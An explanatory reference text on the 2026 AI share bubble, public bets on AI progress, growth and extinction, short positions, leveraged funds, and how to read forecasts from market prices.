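Chip shares had a bubble by the definition used here, and they would also meet the tests in *Bubbles for Fama*. By October 6 the chip index had more than doubled in two years and had beaten the S&P 500 by over 100 percentage points. By the end of November it was more than 40% below its peak. People disagree about whether the shares were mispriced at the peak.

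Both sides can find valuation ratios that support them. In the table, Nvidia's profit is its latest reported quarterly profit, $65.3 billion, multiplied by four, and Anthropic's revenue is the annual rate of $81 billion it had reached by the end of October.

| | Price | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, October 6 | 22 times | Yearly profit |
| Nvidia, December 4 | 13 times | Yearly profit |
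| S&P 500, December 3 | 17 times | Expected profit |
| Cybersecurity companies, autumn | 47 times | Expected profit |
| Anthropic at $83 a share | 19 times | Yearly revenue |
| Anthropic on December 1 | 25 times | Yearly revenue |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | 36 times | Yearly revenue |
| Cisco, March 2000 | About 200 times | Yearly profit |

The case that AI shares are mispriced depends mainly on how much money AI will have to earn. Kiplinger cites an estimate by *The Economist* that the planned data centres need about $3 trillion of AI revenue a year by 2030 to earn an ordinary return. That is 37 times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October, and almost 9% of all workers' pay in OECD countries.

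Peterson's formula gives similarly demanding figures for Anthropic's listing price. At a discount rate of 15% and a cash margin of 25%, the company would need yearly revenue of about $2.3 trillion in ten years to be worth $1.5 trillion. At a 10% rate and a 40% margin, it would need about $600 billion, which would still require revenue to grow by 22% a year for a decade. Anthropic has grown far faster than that, but it made an operating loss of $1.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Peterson notes that companies like Anthropic might also earn money in other ways, such as royalties on drugs that their models help to develop.

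Circular financing also makes demand harder to judge. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion without any money from outside customers. Several suppliers of chips and computing have invested in the AI companies that buy from them. The "Crying Wolf" index also pointed to a bubble in September.

The case against AI shares having been mispriced is that the largest companies were already making enormous profits. Even at their peak, Nvidia's shares were far cheaper relative to profit than Cisco's were in 2000, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown 110% in a year. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which planned more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, are also profitable. In early December the S&P 500's price relative to expected earnings was the lowest since 2023 (CNA's *Wall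 Street ends mixed after US senators grill Nvidia CEO*). Relative to past earnings, its price was close to its average over the previous 30 years.

AI shares have also kept most of their gains. Nvidia was worth about $3.4 trillion on December 4, more than nine times its value at the end of 2022, whereas internet shares lost everything they had gained since early 1998. But December 4 was only two months after Nvidia's peak, and the Nasdaq took two and a half years to fall from its March 2000 peak to its low.

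Nvidia's share price is low relative to its profit, but that profit comes from the spending that investors doubt. If AI companies can't earn enough to pay for their data centres, they will order fewer chips, and 13 times this year's profit could prove a high price. BlackBerry's shares also looked cheap relative to earnings in early 2011, shortly before they collapsed. The dispute over valuation is therefore mostly about AI revenue around 2030. The sceptics' case is strongest against companies that have borrowed against that revenue, since they may not survive if it comes late.

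### Does Pástor and Veronesi's model fit?

In Pástor and Veronesi's 2009 model, shares in a new technology can fall on good news, because investors demand a higher return once the technology's risks affect the whole economy. The autumn of 2026 resembles the model in some ways. AI shares fell much further than others while the technology was advancing quickly, and they became more volatile. The chip index fell 10.7% on November 20, rose 14% on the next trading day and fell 7.9% the day after, according to NDTV Profit and AskTraders' *Qualcomm Gains as Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Recovers Most of Drop*.

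However, the model also predicts that shares in older industries will fall, though less steeply. The S&P 500's 11.6% drop seems to fit, but almost 4 of those points came from Nvidia, which made up roughly 8% of the index at its peak. By December 2 investors were moving money from technology into health care, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average was on its longest winning streak since May 2025. Even on December 4, when Nvidia fell 7.8%, more S&P 500 stocks rose than fell. If investors had come to see AI as a risk to the whole economy, they would have had little reason to bid up these companies' shares.

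Anthropic's rise also fits poorly with the model, in which all companies that use the new technology have the same prospects. Investors seem to have been moving money between AI companies as well as out of AI. The investor Gavin Ezekowitz, quoted by Moran (2026) in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, suggested that investors were starting to value what computing power produces more than the computing power itself. The model also leaves out heavy spending on the technology, which was investors' main worry.

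Profits over the next few years will be a better test, as dividends were for the British railways. Nvidia's profits were still rising in autumn 2026, so its shares fell because investors paid less for each dollar of profit. That could reflect a higher discount rate, as the model predicts, or investors may have expected profits to fall later. If Nvidia's profits hold up, the discount rate will look like the better explanation. If its customers cut their orders, investors will have spotted the overbuilding before it showed up in Nvidia's accounts.

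## What a bet against rapid AI progress pays and costs

Anyone who shorted Nvidia's shares in early October 2026 had made a large profit by December, even though AI kept advancing quickly. People who expect AI progress to disappoint therefore need to choose their bets carefully, because many of the obvious ones depend on something other than AI progress.

### Three claims and three bets

Sceptics about AI often run together three claims:

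- AI will progress slowly.
- Shares in AI companies cost more than they are worth.
- AI companies will earn little profit from what they build.

Whether a technology spreads, whether its makers earn large profits, and whether their shares are worth the price are separate questions. The internet kept spreading after 2000 while internet shares collapsed. Cisco earned large profits for decades, but not large enough to justify its share price in March 2000. Solar manufacturers earned very little, yet their shares would have been a fair purchase in 2010 at a low enough price.

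An investor can even expect both very fast AI progress and worthless shares. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a hedge fund, told investors in November 2026 that superintelligence would arrive by 2028. According to Freedom Bunker's *After Losing 65%, Leopold Aschenbrenner Pens 167-Page Letter Predicting Worthless Nvidia* (2026), he also predicted that about 400 S&P 500 companies, including Nvidia, would be worth little.

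The table shows how three bets against rapid progress would do.

| Bet | Fast progress, AI shares rise | Fast progress, AI shares fall | Slow progress, AI shares rise | Slow progress, AI shares fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling AI shares short | Loses | Gains | Loses | Gains |
| Holding long-term bonds | Probably loses | Unclear | Unclear | Probably gains |
| Wagering directly against fast progress | Loses | Loses | Wins | Wins |

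The short seller's result depends only on share prices. Bond prices depend on interest rates, which should rise if investors come to expect much faster growth. A 30-year bond that makes a single payment at maturity loses about 44% of its value if its yield rises from 3% to 5%. But yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models, and public deficits and inflation also move them. Bonds are therefore a poor way to bet on AI in either direction.

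Only a direct wager depends on progress itself, and only if its terms measure that progress. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Marcus Abramovitch agreed to pay Remmelt Ellen $25,000 if the AI market crashed by the end of 2026. They defined a crash as two of three events: OpenAI's yearly revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's below $400 million, or Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue below $8.5 billion. Ellen put the chance at about 25% and Abramovitch at about 4%. Chip shares then fell by 45%, but Nvidia's revenue reached a record and Anthropic's was growing rapidly, so Ellen has almost certainly lost.

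### Wagers on what AI can do

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, had never lost a public bet when he bet against rapid AI progress in 2023. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his labour economics exam. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) argued that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. He bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, that no AI would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent exams by January 30, 2029. Each staked $500, and Barnett paid his stake in advance.

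GPT-4 took the same exam within three months and scored 73 out of 100, an A and equivalent to the fourth-best result in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that relying on base rates had clearly failed, but he declined to concede because he still saw a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. GPT-4 then scored 74 out of 90 on a new exam, also an A. By mid-2023 Caplan thought Barnett would probably win. Caplan has effectively lost the bet, although it formally runs until 2029.

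Barnett had himself been on the sceptical side a year earlier. In 2022 Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would happen by a set date:

- a score above 80% on every subject in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams
- a single training run using computing hardware worth $1 billion, or an equally extreme amount of computation
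- a score above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems
- a score above 80% on hard programming problems
- a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
- a robot that can reliably wash dishes and put them away
- a Tesla that drives 100,000 miles per major mistake

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 with a deadline of the end of 2025, and Nathan Helm-Burger bet $1,500 against $500 with a deadline of the end of 2029. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Tamay Besiroglu that December, and both paid. They would have lost the bet with Tomás B. anyway, since by summer 2025 models had passed 90% on MATH and reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

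Barnett later said that extending the existing trends would have shown several of the predictions to be poor. He had also taken other people's word that MATH was hard, but when he downloaded it, he found many routine problems. He moved his median date for AI that radically changes the human condition from about 2070 to 2047. He kept it that far off because he still saw a large gap between passing tests and reshaping the economy.

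Barnett was surprised that so few people accepted the offer. This is weak evidence for some readers' conclusion that people who said they expected AI soon didn't really believe it. Even someone certain of winning could have had better uses for the money. If Helm-Burger had set aside his $1,500 until 2030, winning would have paid him under 4% a year, much less than American shares have usually returned.

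Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of today's AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, set a much harder test in December 2024. Under the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by that date. Some are things an ordinary adult can do, such as following the plot of a new film. Others include writing a Pulitzer-quality book or an Oscar-quality screenplay and making a Nobel-quality discovery. Judges may count a task as feasible if it would take about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

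Brundage staked $20,000 against $2,000, which makes sense only if he thought he had at least a 91% chance of winning. We can infer almost nothing about Marcus's view from the odds, because he could have accepted them while expecting to lose. Both men will donate their stakes to charity whatever happens, so the winner gains only the right to choose where the money goes.

In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That estimate is now mostly out of date, because AI has since produced major mathematical results. Marcus also predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*.

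Wagers like this can be hard to settle. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet that AI would be able to draw certain complicated scenes within three years, and he declared victory after three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that professional data labellers then looked at the pictures and decided he was wrong. He won in June 2025, when the three years were up.

### Wagers on economic growth

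Economic growth is closer to what people mean by transformative AI than exam results are. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others bet on whether American GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. The side expecting fast growth staked $60,000 and the other side $240,000. Moll's *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the full terms.

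Growth counts only above the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession won't qualify. The population figure must include only humans, even if official statistics start counting AI systems as people. Stakes rise with inflation, but nobody has put money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll.

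Caplan has made two similar bets. In *Explosive Growth Bet* (2023), he bet Barnett that world output would not grow by 30% in any year before 2043. He argued that even brilliant AI would have to wait for resources, distribution and building permits. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins if world output by 2044 either reaches four times its 2024 level or falls to half of it, so the bet allows for AI bringing abundance or catastrophe. Quadrupling in 20 years requires growth of about 7% a year.

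In the table, the break-even chance is the believer's stake divided by the total of both stakes.

| Wager | Sceptic's stake | Believer's stake | Believer's break-even chance | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, milestones by 2026 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, milestones by 2030 | $500 | $1,500 | 75% | Sceptics conceded in 2023 |
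| Caplan and Barnett, exams by 2029 | $500 | $500 | 50% | Open, but Caplan expects to lose |
| Marcus and Brundage, ten tasks by end of 2027 | $2,000 | $20,000 | 91% | Open |
| Moll and MacAskill's group, 15% growth by end of 2033 | $240,000 | $60,000 | 20% | Open |
| Caplan and Barnett, 30% growth by 2043 | $2,000 | $500 | 20% | Open |
| Caplan and Karnofsky, output by 2044 | $5,000 | $1,000 | 17% | Open |

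So far, sceptics have lost the bets on what AI can do, while the bets on growth remain undecided. A break-even chance only puts a limit on each side's forecast and isn't the forecast itself, and the limit shifts if money would be less useful to the winner. For example, if the believers in Moll's bet expect to be twice as rich when they win, and so value an extra dollar half as much, they need a one in three chance of winning instead of one in five. Caplan and Barnett partly avoided this problem by betting in units of the S&P 500, because $2,000 might be trivial after a growth explosion. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks.

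### Betting on the end of the world

Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win. *Betting on bad futures* describes a way around this that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist first, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

Caplan made such a bet in January 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface at that date (Caplan 2017).

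The money doubles in just under 13 years, so Caplan's yearly return after inflation is

(200/100)^(1/12.96) − 1 = 5.5%

Caplan therefore saw the bet as mainly a forecast that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. For Yudkowsky it was an expensive loan, because an American homeowner could then borrow at about 2% after inflation. At that rate, $200 due in 2030 was worth $155 in 2017, so borrowing from Caplan made sense only if the chance of extinction was at least 35%.

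Yudkowsky explained in a comment under the announcement that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view, so we can't conclude that he thought the chance was 35%. He said he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's luck to save the world. Caplan kept winning his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two in 2016, one against an AI winning at the board game Go and one against Donald Trump becoming president.

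In 2026 Greg Colbourn, who fears extinction from AI, accepted similar terms. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying him $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. Doubling his money in less than four years would give Caplan a return of at least 19% a year. With the same 2% alternative, Colbourn would break even if the chance of extinction by 2030 were about 46%.

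Caplan adds that he has never met anyone worried about AI who claims to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. But lenders limit how much worried people can borrow, and anyone who hopes to prevent a catastrophe has reason to stay solvent. Both extinction bets are still unresolved.

### Selling AI shares short

The table shows how much someone would have gained or lost by shorting $100 of Nvidia shares on each of four dates. It uses the company's market value and leaves out dividends, interest and the cost of borrowing shares.

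| Sold short | Result at the peak, October 6, 2026 | Result on December 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | −$1,500 | −$850 |
| May 25, 2023 | −$510 | −$260 |
| End of 2024 | −$75 | −$3 |
| October 6, 2026 | $0 | +$41 |

Short sellers who started at the end of 2024 were up about 12% in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors and set off one of the largest falls in stock market history, but they had lost that gain by June. Those who started late could also lose money. Anyone who sold Nvidia short at the close on November 20, 2026 lost 31.5% on the next trading day, when Jensen Huang returned.

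Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, has bet against AI shares several times. He used put options, which give the right to sell a share at a fixed price. Unlike a short seller, the buyer of a put can't lose more than the price of the option. Filings by his firm, Scion Asset Management, show puts on a fund of chip shares in September 2023 and on 900,000 Nvidia shares in March 2025. Both positions were gone three months later, by which time chip shares had risen about a fifth and Nvidia about 45%. But prices fell in both periods before they rose, and the filings don't show when Burry sold or how much he made or lost.

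Burry's best-known bet against AI stocks became public in November 2025, when it emerged that his fund, Scion, had held puts on 1 million Nvidia shares and 5 million Palantir shares at the end of September. Newspapers put the bet at $1.1 billion, which was the value of the shares the puts covered. Burry replied that the Palantir puts had cost only $9.2 million. Palantir was trading at about $182, and the puts gave him the right to sell at $50 in 2027. If the stock fell to $30 by then, they would pay $100 million, so a 10% chance of such a fall was enough to justify the price.

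That month Burry deregistered Scion and told clients that his view of what shares were worth had long differed from the market's. He was returning their money almost a year before Nvidia's shares peaked, and clients who kept it in cash made nothing when the shares fell.

### The fund that bet on rapid progress

Aschenbrenner made the opposite bet. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay arguing that AI would need huge amounts of chips, power and data centres. Late that year he started a hedge fund of the same name with about $225 million, according to Protos' *Leopold Aschenbrenner is back to losing money in AI stocks* (2026). Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

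The German market report *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026) puts the fund's returns after fees at 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. By early July the fund managed about $45 billion, including borrowed money and private holdings.

Then AI hardware shares fell sharply, and the fund lost 67% in July. On July 24 Aschenbrenner was still inviting clients to add money on August 1, as Freedom Bunker's *How Merciless The Market Is* (2026) reports. The banks that had lent to the fund demanded more collateral. At the end of the month the fund sold about $16 billion of shares in a single trade, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, and Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, bought them. Those shares rose by 20% or more that day.

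Press reports put the fund's leverage at about four to one, but Aschenbrenner says it began July with long positions worth 1.6 times its capital and short positions equal to its capital. His figures fit the loss better. If $160 of shares fell by 35% and $100 of shorted shares rose by 10%, the fund would lose $66 of every $100 of capital. With $400 of shares for every $100 of capital, a 25% fall would have wiped it out. The two accounts may also use different definitions of capital, because much of the fund's money was in private companies that it couldn't quickly sell.

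Many of the fund's short positions added to its losses instead of offsetting some of them. Some of the software and outsourcing companies it had shorted rose by as much as 50%. Aschenbrenner had bet that AI would hurt these companies, but investors were deciding at the time that it wouldn't, at least for now. The fund had also shorted the memory-chip maker Micron, which fell about 30%, while owning its rivals SK Hynix and Kioxia, which fell 55–65%.

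The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Bloomberg's *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Wild Third Quarter, Report Says*. IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026) shows how both figures can be true: £100 grew to £539 by the end of June, then fell to about £189. The 88.5% gain overstates how clients as a group did, because anyone who joined at the end of June had £35 left from each £100 and needed a gain of 186% to break even.

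Aschenbrenner repaid the loans, closed the short positions and began buying shares and options that he paid for in full. Those holdings then collapsed in price in the autumn. SharonAI, his largest listed holding at the end of September, fell 58% in October, according to NDTV Profit (2026), although the filing doesn't show whether he still owned it. He blamed the way he had built the fund, and still expects leading AI companies' combined revenue to exceed $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Sen reports in *Situational Awareness Lost 65% in Q3* that he may eventually borrow and sell short again, at lower levels.

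### How leverage ruins an investor who is right

Suppose an investor with $100 borrows $300 and buys $400 of AI shares. The lender requires that the shares be worth no more than five times the investor's own capital. The shares fall by 10% three times, and after each fall the investor has to sell some to get back within the limit.

| | Share price | Shares held before selling | Debt before selling | Investor's capital | Shares held after selling |
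|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | $400 | $300 | $100 | $400 |
| First fall | $0.90 | $360 | $300 | $60 | $300 |
| Second fall | $0.81 | $270 | $240 | $30 | $150 |
| Third fall | $0.73 | $135 | $120 | $15 | $75 |

If the price then returns to its starting level of $1, the investor has about $43, a loss of 57%. The lender forced sales at low prices, so few shares remained to gain from the recovery. If the price later doubles to $2, the investor has about $146 before interest. Someone who had bought $100 of shares without borrowing would have $200.

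A sudden fall of 25% would have left the leveraged investor with nothing, even if they were right about the technology, because an empty account cannot gain from a later rise.

### From market prices to forecasts

Long-term interest rates suggest that investors aren't confident transformative AI will arrive within a decade. That is weaker than the first step of the argument that "markets do not expect transformative AI, so it will not happen."

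The second step is that investors are right, but their record with AI is mixed. They missed the demand for Nvidia's chips at the end of 2022, even though most of the evidence was public. Enthusiasts have made bad forecasts too. *2025 in AI predictions* lists several that failed, including an offer to bet up to $100,000 that one company would have human-level AI by the end of 2025.

We can use Bayes' rule to judge how far a price should move a forecast. Someone who sees a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2045 starts with odds of 0.43 to 1. They should multiply those odds by the probability of seeing today's prices if it will arrive by then, divided by the probability of seeing them if it won't. The probabilities below are rough judgements based on the cases in this reference.

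| Observation | Probability if transformative AI is coming by 2045 | Probability if it is not | A 30% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term interest rates give no clear sign of it | 80% | 95% | 27% |
| AI shares become very expensive | 60% | 50% | 34% |
| AI shares then crash | 50% | 55% | 28% |

The first row moves the forecast by only three points because investors could easily miss something 20 years away, and rates might stay low even if they expected it. Someone who trusts bond investors more might replace the 80% with 50%, which would cut the forecast to 18%. For a forecast of transformative AI within two or three years, 50% is more reasonable, since the effects should soon be visible to everyone.

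The opposite argument, that transformative AI must be coming because AI shares are high, is no stronger. Investors have bid up shares in many technologies that were merely useful. The planned data centres need about $3 trillion of revenue a year to pay for themselves, under 3% of the world economy. AI could earn that by becoming a very large industry without causing explosive economic growth. The crash in autumn 2026 is equally weak evidence against transformative AI, because shares in successful technologies often crash too.

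If we treat the three observations as independent, together they leave the forecast at 28%. A rise in interest rates that inflation, deficits and borrowing couldn't explain would change the forecast much more. Under the assumptions in the first row, such a rise is four times as likely if transformative AI is coming as if it isn't, so seeing one would raise the forecast from 30% to 63%.

These adjustments also assume that the forecaster hasn't already used the same evidence as investors. Someone who arrived at 30% partly by looking at AI companies' revenue shouldn't treat share prices based on that revenue as new evidence.

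### Disagreeing with the market

Someone who thinks AI shares are too expensive can own fewer of them. This gives up some profit if prices keep rising, but it can't bankrupt anyone and doesn't require predicting when prices will fall. An investor with an ordinary index fund already has a large stake in AI, so selling part of that stake and buying shares in other companies is a real bet against AI shares.

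People who want to bet more actively have to decide how much they can afford to lose. The Kelly criterion, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets, sets the stake as a share of wealth at

f = p − (1 − p)/b

where p is the chance of winning and b is the profit on each dollar staked. At the odds in Moll's bet, a believer who sees a 30% chance of explosive growth should stake 12.5% of their wealth. If the chance is really 20%, they should stake nothing. A sceptic who puts it at 10% should stake half of everything they own, which is a good reason not to follow the formula literally when the probability is a guess. Many investors stake half the Kelly amount or less.

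The right stake also depends on what else the person could lose. Suppose a translator sees a 20% chance that AI will destroy their income, and $10,000 of AI shares would triple in that case and otherwise fall by half. The expected profit is zero (0.2 × $20,000 − 0.8 × $5,000), but the shares could still be worth owning as insurance because they would gain value when the translator most needed the money. The insurance fails if AI destroys the translator's income but competition keeps AI companies' profits small. The translator would then lose both the income and some of their savings.
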